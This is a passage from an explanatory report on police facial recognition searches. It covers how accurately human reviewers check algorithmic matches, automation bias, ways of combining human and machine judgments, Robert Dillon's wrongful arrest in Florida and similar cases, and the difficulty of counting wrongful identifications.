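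Reviewers also accepted only 67% of the correct matches. An untrained reviewer's acceptance is useful evidence, but it leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose one in ten of the candidates they see is the right person. At the strictest level, reviewers would accept 6.7 correct candidates and 18.9 wrong ones out of every hundred, so only about 26% of those accepted would be correct. At the loosest level, the figure would be 47%.

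Strict thresholds remove far more errors than they add, even though they make human oversight harder, as Edakoth and colleagues warn. In ten million comparisons between strangers, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept roughly 880 of them. A rate of one in 100,000 produces only 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept between 20 and 30. The danger is that a police force adopts a strict threshold and then trusts its reviewers to catch the remaining false matches.

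At the strictest level, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from a fourth, although the four were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that police and other buyers should consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them. That is sensible, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces, so one unusually convincing pair could account for much of the difference.

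Police reviewers face a harder task than the volunteers in the experiment did. The experiment's pictures were all of the quality used to enrol people in an identity system, with a plain background and the face turned to the camera, and the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. In a gallery of 16.5 million images, the 16 or so strangers most similar to a probe are in the top one in a million, which is beyond the strictest level tested. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at that level of similarity.

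### Do trained examiners make 30% errors?

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that professional examiners have had an average error rate of about 30% in simulated searches. The figure is accurate but comes from very few people. White and colleagues tested seven examiners at the Australian Passport Office, who got 69.1% of candidate lists right. Towler and colleagues also report 69%, apparently from the same data.

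Each list in that test showed eight faces, and half of the lists included the applicant. The other passport officers, who used the software in their daily work, got 48.1% right, and untrained people got 47.6%. Answering "none of them" every time would have scored 50%. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong people, not because they missed the applicant less often.

The 30% figure is a poor estimate for criminal investigations because participants had only 18 seconds per list, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. Examiners work slowly, feature by feature. In another test that Towler and colleagues describe, examiners outperformed students when they had 30 seconds to look at a pair of faces, but not when they had two seconds. An examiner with an afternoon to work and an adult suspect should make fewer errors, though a blurred CCTV still would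 probably lead to more.

Examiners do much better when they compare one pair at a time. The best-known test, which Phillips and others published in 2018, used 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The 184 participants included 57 forensic examiners and 13 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. According to Towler and colleagues, the examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms all reached similarly high accuracy, between 83% and 96%. Accuracy here means the chance that someone rates a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair, which would be 50% for guessing, so a score of 90% does not mean that one answer in ten is wrong.

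Towler and colleagues used the same measure in a professional test with 20 pairs typical of high-quality casework.

| Who made the comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, working as teams | 97.4% |
| Individual forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| Neural networks | 87.6% |
| Untrained people | 76.2% |

The differences between the examiners, super-recognisers and networks were small enough to be due to chance. But the examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person, a mistake no examiner made.

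### What poor images do to reviewers

Matching a person to CCTV footage is difficult even when the person is in the room. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants compared footage with someone in front of them. They missed 22% of the true matches and accepted 17% of the false ones.

Curley and colleagues also measured the effect of resolution. They showed 195 people clips of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants were right about 82% of the time with clips of 640 × 480 pixels and 78% with clips of 192 × 144. This small difference is weak evidence of how people would do with a dark still from a shop's ceiling camera, because the clips were five-second videos made for research and participants had to remember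 the face instead of comparing two pictures side by side.

Poor images may also reduce the advantage of expertise. White and colleagues note that in earlier studies, examiners' advantage was clearest when they had good pictures and plenty of time. An examiner who does well with passport photographs may therefore be less reliable with a face 14 pixels wide.

### When reviewers see the software's answer

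Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, participants saw labels, supposedly from an algorithm, indicating whether two faces matched. They followed the labels even after being told to ignore them. In the 2020 study *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found that seeing a verdict also made people more certain of answers that agreed with it.

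However, a drop in accuracy after a wrong verdict is not always due to bias. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found that people were 29.2% less accurate when the software was wrong than when it was right, but the pairs that fool software may also be harder for people. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, avoided this problem by having a simulated system make mistakes only on pairs that people usually judged correctly. Participants still often failed to correct its mistakes. They also overruled many of its correct answers, so they did worse than the system would have done alone.

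A score seems to influence reviewers less than a verdict does. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a real surveillance picture of a suspect and three similar-looking candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the highest-scoring face as the most similar to the suspect, but they did not choose it significantly more often. Of those who chose someone, 34.5% picked the candidate with 98 and 33.6% picked the one with 84.

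In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka described one candidate, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes. He received 51.2% of the choices, about twice as many as either of the others. This effect is worrying for custody databases, where everyone has been arrested at least once and a reviewer may be able to see why. How it compares with the effect of scores is less certain, because one task used white faces and the other Black faces. Most participants also failed an attention check.

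The more basic finding is that most people picked a candidate even though none was the suspect. About 74% did so in the task with scores and 57% in the task with criminal records, although the instructions allowed them to answer "none of them".

A candidate's rank in the search results can also influence reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Face reviewers may well do the same. They may also rely more on the software when they are in a hurry. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found this effect when the software gave verdicts.

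### Combining human and machine judgments

A reviewer and an algorithm can do better together if each judges the pictures independently and someone averages their ratings. Suppose a reviewer rates a pair 2 on a scale from 1 (certainly different) to 5 (certainly the same), and the software's score converts to 4 on that scale, so the combined rating is 3. The reviewer never sees the software's score and so cannot be influenced by it.

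*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) worked out when this helps, using the ratings that 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, had given 84 pairs of faces. On the accuracy measure described above, the algorithm scored 94.7%. Averaging its ratings with each person's raised mean accuracy to 96.2%, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone.

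Combining a person's judgments with the algorithm's usually improved the result if the person was up to 9.2 percentage points less accurate than the algorithm, but usually made it worse if the person was further behind. When Phillips and colleagues combined only the suitable people with the algorithm and used the algorithm alone in place of the others, the mean rose to 96.9%.

Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 2018 test. The algorithm alone scored 95.8%, but averaging its answers with everyone's lowered the mean to 94.4%. Selective combination raised it to 97.5%. These gains may shrink with new people and pictures, because the cut-offs were set and scored on the same answers. The method also requires an agency to test its reviewers first.

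Combining human and network judgments works because people and networks make different mistakes. When Towler and colleagues compared similarity ratings for pairs of different people, humans tended to give slightly lower ratings to the pairs that the networks rated higher. That result comes from only seven pairs, but it fits the success of mixed teams in their test.

Averaging a reviewer's rating with the score that put a candidate on the list would be a mistake, though. Every leading candidate has a high score, including people who are not the suspect, so the average would favour them all. It would be better to average the rating with a score from a second, different algorithm, although earlier sections showed that different networks can give the same lookalike a high score.

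### Designing a better review

Hiding scores, names and criminal records until the reviewer has recorded a decision takes little effort. Stewart and Kukucka also recommend shuffling the candidates. A reviewer can also write down the visible features of the thief's face before opening the list, so that a candidate's features do not shape what the reviewer sees in the still. The reviewer will still know that software chose the candidates. Hiding a score may not help if a bare verdict replaces it. In *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024), people were equally accurate with a score or a verdict, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

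Showing reviewers the software's answer only after they have decided helps less than might be expected. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge pairs of faces first and see the software's verdict only if it disagreed. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the software's own 92.5% but not significantly better than when people saw every verdict immediately.

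The results were worse on the pairs that the software got wrong. People independently made the same mistake as the software in about 26% of these cases, so no warning appeared. When the software contradicted a correct answer, people abandoned their answer about 16% of the time. Overall, they got 38% of these pairs wrong, compared with 28% when they saw the verdict from the start. Only nine pairs had wrong verdicts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still suggest that a reviewer's first answer should stand unless there is a recorded reason to change it.

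There is better evidence for an independent second review. In Towler and colleagues' test, averaging the separate judgments of two or three experts was about as accurate as using the laboratory teams. If two untrained reviewers each accept 21% of close false matches, and their errors are independent, both will accept only about 4% of them. But both will also accept only 45% of the correct matches, and a very convincing lookalike may fool both reviewers.

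The second reviewer should not know the first one's choice. In a study by Curley and colleagues, participants correctly rejected about 76% of the wrong faces when told that a super-recogniser had seen a match, and 83% when told that the super-recogniser had seen no match. Participants who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible to this influence. In Britain, an investigating officer repeats the operator's comparison. The officer's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation if the officer receives only the candidate the operator picked.

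Training is a less certain remedy. Curley and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 studies in which training reviewers brought no overall improvement. But teaching people to examine particular features has helped in some experiments, and forensic examiners' long training may partly explain their skill. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* that officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing them with the person present, and that accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training.

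Selecting reviewers by testing them looks more promising, because individuals differ so much. In White and colleagues' candidate-list test, passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%. Seven super-recognisers later averaged 76% on the same kind of test, similar to the examiners' 69%. Agencies should test people more than once on lookalikes selected by the software, because a reputation for remembering faces is not enough. Curley and colleagues cite a study in which only three of 30 police officers already screened as super-recognisers did consistently well on three difficult tests.

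Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers screen candidate lists quickly and pass possible matches to forensic examiners. This suits both groups' strengths, as long as the examiners judge independently and nobody treats the super-recogniser's confidence as proof. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding photographs of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, to the lists. If a reviewer picked one, the agency would know it was a mistake, and over time it could estimate its error rate.

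Reviewers also need permission to answer "cannot tell". In Towler and colleagues' test, forensic examiners gave an inconclusive answer in 9.1% of comparisons, while super-recognisers did so in 0.3%. The examiners gave this answer more often on the pairs that super-recognisers tended to get wrong, which helped the examiners avoid confident mistakes. An inconclusive answer protects people only if police then leave the candidate out of the investigation, instead of showing the face to a witness anyway.

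## How does a wrong match become an arrest?

A wrong match can lead to an arrest when police support it with evidence that depends on the match and set aside evidence that contradicts it. This appears to have happened to Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested him at home on a charge of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later.

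Most of the detail below comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which Dillon's lawyers filed in July 2026 against the city of Jacksonville Beach, the sheriff of Jacksonville and two officers. A complaint states what the plaintiff intends to prove, so this account of the investigation is an allegation except where it cites another source. The lawyers make some claims "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but lack direct knowledge. The ACLU of Florida, one of the groups representing Dillon, last updated its case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the day after the lawyers first sued in June. The page listed the case as filed and mentioned no answer from the defendants and no ruling. The police replies below are public statements, not court filings.

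### A photograph of a screen

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and phoned her mother, and he left with his food. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer photographed a computer screen showing the footage. In the pictures, the man's face is low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lawyers also believe police used these pictures for the face search, although the investigating officer had the footage itself.

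Photographing a screen adds glare, distorts colours and loses resolution. In Ugail and colleagues' experiment, this kind of damage cut the share of people a network recognised from 100% to 33.3%. Those errors were misses, and a miss would not have implicated Dillon. A ranked list of candidates could, because it can place a stranger at the top. If the culprit was in the gallery, a bad picture could have lowered his score below those of strangers who resembled him. Every candidate would have been a stranger if he wasn't in the gallery, even with a perfect picture.

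The obvious check was to copy the video file and choose the best frame. The restaurant's manager had also told police that the man was a regular customer, so older recordings might have shown his face more clearly. The lawyers believe the investigating officer never looked for those recordings.

McDonald's may even have had the man's name. He didn't order at the counter, so the lawyers infer that he ordered online or through the company's app. They say app orders require an account linked to a payment method, a phone number or an email address. He may have used a self-service kiosk, but a card payment there could also have led to him. The lawyers believe that police never asked for any of these records. The records could have cleared Dillon and might also have identified the man in the footage.

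### The "93% match"

In late November the investigating officer sent the pictures to nearby police agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email on 15 December. According to the officer's notes, the sergeant had submitted the pictures to a facial recognition program, which "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the footage. The other candidates' scores would have shown the officer whether several people resembled the suspect about equally. But the lawyers believe that the email did not mention the other candidates or the poor quality of the pictures, or warn that the result was only a lead. There is no sign that the officer asked for the candidate list. The lawyers also believe that no second examiner compared the faces.

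The sheriff's office had reason to know that a single name could mislead detectives. In 2015 its analyst sent detectives the photograph and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch, and police then arrested him over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The software had rated the match as low confidence, and the detectives later conceded they had not received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch said the match was false, but he could not get enough of the search records to challenge it properly, so his case doesn't show whether the software was wrong.

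The investigating officer phoned Dillon the afternoon the email arrived. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls the officer replying, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then rang the police in both cities to ask about the call. Employees at both departments told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam, and he heard nothing more for eight months.

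Dillon's denial alone was weak evidence, because a guilty man might also have denied everything, but Dillon had given the officer facts to check. A scar might not show in a blurred picture, so its absence from the footage would not have cleared him, but the manager had seen the regular customer several times and could have said whether that man had one. Dillon had also offered to cooperate, and his phone location or bank records might have shown where he was on 2 November. The officer allegedly checked none of this and left the call out of the case file.

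### What the manager saw

On 10 January 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer showed the manager a photo array with Dillon and five other men. She looked at the photographs one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

She was working that night but told police that she was busy and did not see or hear all of the man's interaction with the girl. The complaint therefore says that she was not an eyewitness to it. That may be a slight overstatement, since she also said that his behaviour towards the girl had given her "a weird feeling". She also knew the man by sight, so she was probably a better witness to his face than someone who had seen only the video.

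Her choice of Dillon's photograph supported the case against him, but the rest of her evidence weakened it. She told police she knew the man because he came in regularly, and Dillon lived about five hours away. She also said the man had stopped coming after the incident. Someone who lived nearby might have stayed away to avoid the police, but Dillon says he had never been there.

Accounts differ on how many witnesses picked Dillon. Action News Jax, a local television station, reported that two people did, citing the police report. The complaint describes only the manager's identification and says that police never showed the girl any photographs. A second identification would have strengthened the case less than it might seem, because both witnesses would have chosen from photographs of the same lookalike and the same five fillers (the other people in the array).

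### Why a photo array cannot confirm a face match

In an ordinary investigation, police might suspect someone because they found stolen goods in his house. If he is innocent, there is no reason to expect him to look more like the culprit than the fillers (the other people in the photo lineup) do. So if a witness picks him out of six photographs, that is new evidence.

Face-search software selects a candidate because he resembles the person in the probe image. If the match is wrong, the innocent candidate probably still looks like the culprit. Police then choose lineup fillers who resemble the candidate, so any resemblance between a filler and the culprit is mostly indirect and usually weaker.

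Cosine similarity, the measure most face software uses, illustrates the difference. Suppose the candidate's embedding has a similarity of 0.6 to both the culprit's and a filler's. If the culprit and the filler differ from the candidate in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Witnesses do not compare lists of numbers, but the innocent candidate is still likely to be the closest match to the face they remember.

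This can make a confident identification almost worthless. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time, an innocent suspect in an ordinary array 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

| | Ordinary suspect | Suspect from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Picked if guilty | 70% | 70% |
| Picked if innocent | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 14 | 1.4 |
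| Chance of guilt before the array | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of guilt after a pick | 61% | 13% |

In both columns, police see a witness point to the suspect's photograph. If they overlook how they found the suspect, they may treat a 13% chance of guilt as if it were 61%.

The complaint also criticises the officer for showing all six photographs together, which lets a witness choose the closest face instead of comparing each one with their memory of the culprit. Showing them one at a time might have reduced that risk, but Dillon would still have looked more like the culprit than the fillers did. Choosing fillers who resemble the culprit rather than the candidate would be fairer, but it would be difficult because the software has already searched millions of photographs for close resemblances.

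A photo array can still help an innocent candidate if the witness remembers the culprit well enough to reject all six photographs. But it is a poor test of a face match, because a lookalike is more likely than other people to be picked. Phone records, payments and fingerprints are better checks because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

In more than half of the 15 American cases that Dillon's lawyers count, a witness picked the software's false match from a photo array. In others, an officer compared the faces and approved the match. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks this way in 2019, and he spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had a verifiable alibi. Both checks are weak because anyone who compares the pictures will see the resemblance that the software found.

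### No trace of Dillon's vehicles

The investigating officer requested one check that did not depend on Dillon's face. The day before the array, he asked for number-plate data on Dillon's two vehicles for 1 to 3 November. The results came two days after the array. Automatic plate readers had not recorded either vehicle anywhere in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach.

This result did not clear Dillon on its own, because he could have travelled in another car or avoided the cameras. If he was the man in the restaurant, and there was an even chance that he drove one of his own vehicles and an 80% chance that a reader would then have recorded it, the chance of finding no trace would be 60%. If he wasn't the man, it would be almost 100%. On those assumptions, the result would count only slightly against the match.

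The result mattered more alongside the manager's evidence. To be a regular customer, Dillon would have had to make a round trip of over 600 miles for each visit, and those trips would probably have left some trace. Police could have searched for his vehicles in Duval County on other dates, or near Fort Myers on the evening of the incident, if those records still existed. The officer allegedly did nothing more with the result.

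Future investigators in the county may not have this check. Action News Jax's *Jacksonville Sheriff’s Office will ‘discontinue’ use of automated license plate reader cameras* (2026) reports that the sheriff will stop using the cameras throughout the county to comply with a directive from the state's transport department.

### What the judge did not see

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when the investigating officer applied for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

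The application reported the "93% match" and said that the manager had picked the man whom facial recognition had identified, which made the array look like separate confirmation. According to the complaint, the application also called the array sequential, though the manager had seen all six photographs together, and said that the manager had given a description similar to the girl's. It did not include the girl's description, and Dillon's lawyers question whether police ever obtained one.

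The application left out the plate-reader results and the fact that the culprit was a regular customer. It also omitted Dillon's home in Fort Myers, his denial and his scar. It did not mention the poor quality of the pictures or the department's own policy that face search results are only leads.

The application contained no evidence, apart from Dillon's appearance, that placed him in Jacksonville Beach. A supervisor, prosecutor or judge might have exposed the error by asking for some. The lawyers say no supervisor in the department reviewed the application.

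The Jacksonville Beach police replied that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. That office could have asked more questions, but neither a prosecutor nor a judge can consider a plate search that the application does not mention. The lawyers say that the officer left out these facts knowingly or recklessly. A court would have to decide whether that is true, but the omissions would have misled the judge just as much if they were an honest mistake.

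Dillon spent a night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bail. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. It took almost a year to remove the arrest from his record.

### Is a match "only a lead"?

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the FACES search system, blames the investigating officer. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the office says facial recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that its training describes the software as "an investigative tool only". It says responsibility lies solely with any officer who treated a result as probable cause, the reasonable basis in evidence that American police need for an arrest. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office attributes the arrest to "a people problem".

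This defence has some merit, because an officer who treated the match as a clue could have tested it by using ordinary records to check how far Dillon was from the restaurant. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, in a passage quoted by the ACLU, calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more" and tells officers to corroborate it with other facts.

But the Jacksonville Beach police deny relying on the match alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that they also cite the two witnesses. If a photo array counts as corroboration, an officer can follow the "only a lead" rule and still arrest a lookalike.

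The department's written policy described results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to base any action on the agency's own decision about identity. It did not specify what evidence that decision needed, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a witness's choice was enough.

The ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) that extra investigative steps can make an unreliable result worse. A photo array can do this, because a witness may confidently identify someone whose match was doubtful. But the plate search gave police a reason to doubt the match. A warning is therefore useful only if it tells officers which kinds of evidence to look for.

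Later arrests suggest that a general warning is not enough. In September 2019, Detroit's police adopted a policy that a search result is a lead, not a positive identification. They still wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, after a false match and a photo array.

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said in 2025 that he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause, "because that's not how it works". In March 2026 his office wrongfully arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for stealing a car, according to the complaint. Staff had called the face match an "85% match", and the only further step was to show the victim a photo array. Richardson was at work 400 miles away at the time of the theft, and Gizmodo reports that he shared his timesheets as evidence. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his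 home and custody of two of his children.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another wrongful arrest by the same sheriff's office. Deputies handcuffed an assistant supermarket manager in front of customers and colleagues and accused him of enticing a 13-year-old girl online. A court order then separated him from his daughter for a time.

### Five other wrongful arrests

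The following cases show which parts of Dillon's experience were unusual and which were not.

| Person arrested | Source of the image | Corroboration sought | Time held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Phone photographs of a screen (alleged) | Photo array, plate search | Overnight | Charges dropped |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Shop camera | Photo array | About 30 hours | Charges dropped, $300,000 settlement |
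| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, 2021 | Transit camera, face partly covered | Photo array | More than 16 months | Charges dropped |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Grainy CCTV | Photo array | More than two days | Charges dropped |
| Angela Lipps, for police in Fargo, 2025 | Bank camera | Officer's comparison with other photographs | More than five months | Charges dropped |
| Alvi Choudhury, England, 2026 | CCTV of a burglary | Officers' comparison of the faces | About ten hours | No charge |

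The Robert Williams case had an even weaker witness than Dillon's. Detroit police showed a photo array to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had not been there during the theft. Her choice could show only that Williams looked like the man in the video, which was why police had put him in the array.

In Gatlin's case, the witness was the victim, a security guard whose attackers left him with a brain injury. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the guard struggled to remember the assault and that a detective steered him towards Gatlin's photograph. The probe image showed a man in a hood and a surgical mask. Gatlin's long detention also shows that a court case may not correct a false match quickly, even when the evidence is this weak.

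Police arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked his photograph, even though the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter, *The New York Times* reported in 2025. That mismatch should have cleared him, and it was visible without any records. A face search does not consider height or weight, so checking them can easily rule out a lookalike. Williams's phone also placed him about 12 miles away.

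Lipps lived in Tennessee, and police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. A detective compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs and thought they showed the same woman. Her lawyer later produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee when the crimes took place. Police could have obtained similar records before her arrest.

In several of these cases, the suspect lived far from the crime, which should have prompted more checks. The distance sometimes prolonged the detention, because one state held the suspect while another arranged a transfer. Randal Quran Reid had never been to Louisiana when police in Georgia arrested him on a Louisiana warrant in 2022. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that he spent nearly a week in jail.

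Choudhury's arrest is the closest English parallel. *The Guardian* reported in February 2026 that police took him from his home in Southampton over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. His image was in the gallery because of an earlier arrest that had led to no charge. Thames Valley Police said that officers decided to arrest him based on their own visual assessment after the software's match. The Home Office relies on this human check, and here it failed. Police released him within a day, which limited the harm.

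### Software, image or investigation?

It is hard to say whether the software failed in Dillon's case, because nobody has publicly identified the culprit. If the culprit was not in the gallery, a search without a strict threshold would still have returned innocent people, with one of them ranked first. That would be a weakness of the method rather than a malfunction. If the culprit was in the gallery and the software ranked Dillon above him, it made an error that a better algorithm might have avoided.

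It is also uncertain which program produced the 93%. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the June version of the lawsuit, says that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses FACES for its searches. The July version says only that the office has access to several systems, including FACES, and no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. Without the program's name, its threshold and the full candidate list, independent test results cannot show how likely this error was.

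If the lawyers are right about the phone photographs, the image was poor, but its quality did not necessarily cause the false match. The best test, which does not appear in the complaint, would be to repeat the search with a frame copied directly from the video, using the same software and gallery. If Dillon's score fell sharply, the poor image probably contributed, but if he remained at the top, he may simply look like the culprit.

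More is known about the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest. Merino and colleagues' reconstruction showed that the probe image was poor and that only one of the two algorithms listed him. The choice of software therefore mattered, as did the analyst's decision to choose Williams over eight higher-ranked candidates. The published accounts of the Gatlin, Trevis Williams, Lipps and Choudhury cases do not include a comparable search record, so they cannot show how much of the error came from the software and how much from the image.

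The investigative failures are easier to establish. Police could have asked how a man from Fort Myers came to be a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach, regardless of what the software did or how bad the image was. In the other cases, they could have checked a suspect's height, bank records or whereabouts. These checks would have been just as useful after a search with a perfect photograph, because that can also return a lookalike.

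A cleared suspect can be matched again, because the resemblance that led to the arrest remains. Dillon's lawyers believe that his photographs are still in the gallery and that he cannot have them removed. If police search again for the man from the McDonald's, the software may well return Dillon.

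## How often are people wrongly identified?

Nobody yet knows how often a face search with a surveillance image leads police to the wrong person. Calculating a rate requires the number of errors and the number of times an error could have happened. The recorded errors are mostly arrests that led to a lawsuit or a news story, and police rarely publish how many people they investigate because of a search.

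The error rate also depends on the denominator. In an invented example, a force runs 10,000 searches in a year, approaches 1,500 people as a result and arrests 600 of them. Later evidence shows that 60 of the people approached, including six of those arrested, were not the person in the image. The force could truthfully report an error rate of 0.6% of searches, 4% of people approached or 1% of arrests.

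### Counting wrongful arrests

The Dillon complaint counts 15 American cases, as does the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published in June. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), published the following day, also credits the ACLU but gives "at least 14" since 2019. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a Ms Williams and at least thirteen others, for a total of at least 14. That list includes only people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because American police relied on an incorrect face search result.

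The local broadcaster News4JAX reports a much higher number in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police* (2026), with more than two dozen people wrongfully arrested after facial recognition identified them. "After" is a looser test than "because of reliance on", which may explain part of the gap. The ACLU's figure of "at least 15" is the safer count for the United States because it has a clearer definition and a list of names behind it, though it may already be out of date.

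Cases can take years to surface. Ms Williams was still trying to recover five years after her arrest. Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in 2025, did not sue until September 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

Sometimes the person arrested does not know that software was involved. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Alvi Choudhury, the Southampton man arrested over a burglary in Milton Keynes, learned of it a week later, and only because he had complained. Thames Valley Police conceded that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. By the same reasoning, a force could class the arrest as a human error and report no facial recognition error.

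Most lesser mistakes leave no public record. If officers visit the passer-by from the station, accept her alibi and leave, no court file shows that she was suspected. The lists also omit convicted people who still say the match was false, unless someone proves them right. The known cases probably over-represent people with good alibis. Jalil Richardson had timesheets from a job 400 miles away, but someone who was home alone may never be able to show that the software was wrong.

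The true number of wrongful arrests is therefore hard to estimate from the published count. The 15 known cases imply a total of 30 if half of all wrongful arrests become public, but 1,500 if one in a hundred does.

### Counting searches

Britain at least publishes search volumes, while the United States has no equivalent national total. British police ran 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to 31 March 2026, according to CaraComp, which attributes the figure to the police inspectorate. That is about 15% more than in 2024. About 216,000 of the searches (74%) returned at least one possible match.

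Dividing one well-documented wrongful arrest, Choudhury's, by all those searches would give an almost meaningless error rate of about one in 290,000. We would have to assume that no other mistake happened, and we would be counting every search that returned no candidates or in which a reviewer rejected them all.

There can also be more searches than suspects, because three stills of one thief can mean three searches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) counts probe images and gives these totals for searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24.

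| Force | Searches |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 31,078 |
| Greater Manchester Police | 5,290 |
| Police Scotland | 3,813 |
| South Wales Police | 1,727 |

The Metropolitan Police searched about eight times as often as Police Scotland, for a population less than twice as large. Some of that difference may reflect crime levels, but forces may also search in different kinds of cases, with different shares of suspects in the gallery, and a single national rate would hide any such differences.

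### The inspectorate's report

The best evidence on what British police do with the results comes from an inspection by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which reported in November 2026. According to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan*, the government asked for the inspection after the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the software, and wanted the Forensic Science Regulator to support it.

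Inspectors found blurred probe images and investigators who did not know that a result is only intelligence. They also found that some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on results and took inappropriate action. Its summary does not say how many cases inspectors reviewed, so "some" and "a small number" cannot be converted into rates.

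Another weakness CaraComp lists among the findings is that police do not always log their searches, though Bot Mutiny attributes that point to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. If it is right, even the figure of 291,341 may be too low, and some people could become suspects without any record of why. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that earlier audits by the data-protection regulator also found mixed compliance among a sample of forces.

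Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that the national database probably held "several million" such images. A search can still return anyone in those images as a false candidate.

### What do police gain?

The clearest benefit is speed, which matters when a violent suspect is at large. A South Wales Police study found that identifications took around 14 days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. The same force used CCTV images, some from a bus, to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman who had just got off the bus. A court jailed him for life in 2021. A quick, correct identification can also protect innocent people, because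 police then have no reason to question them.

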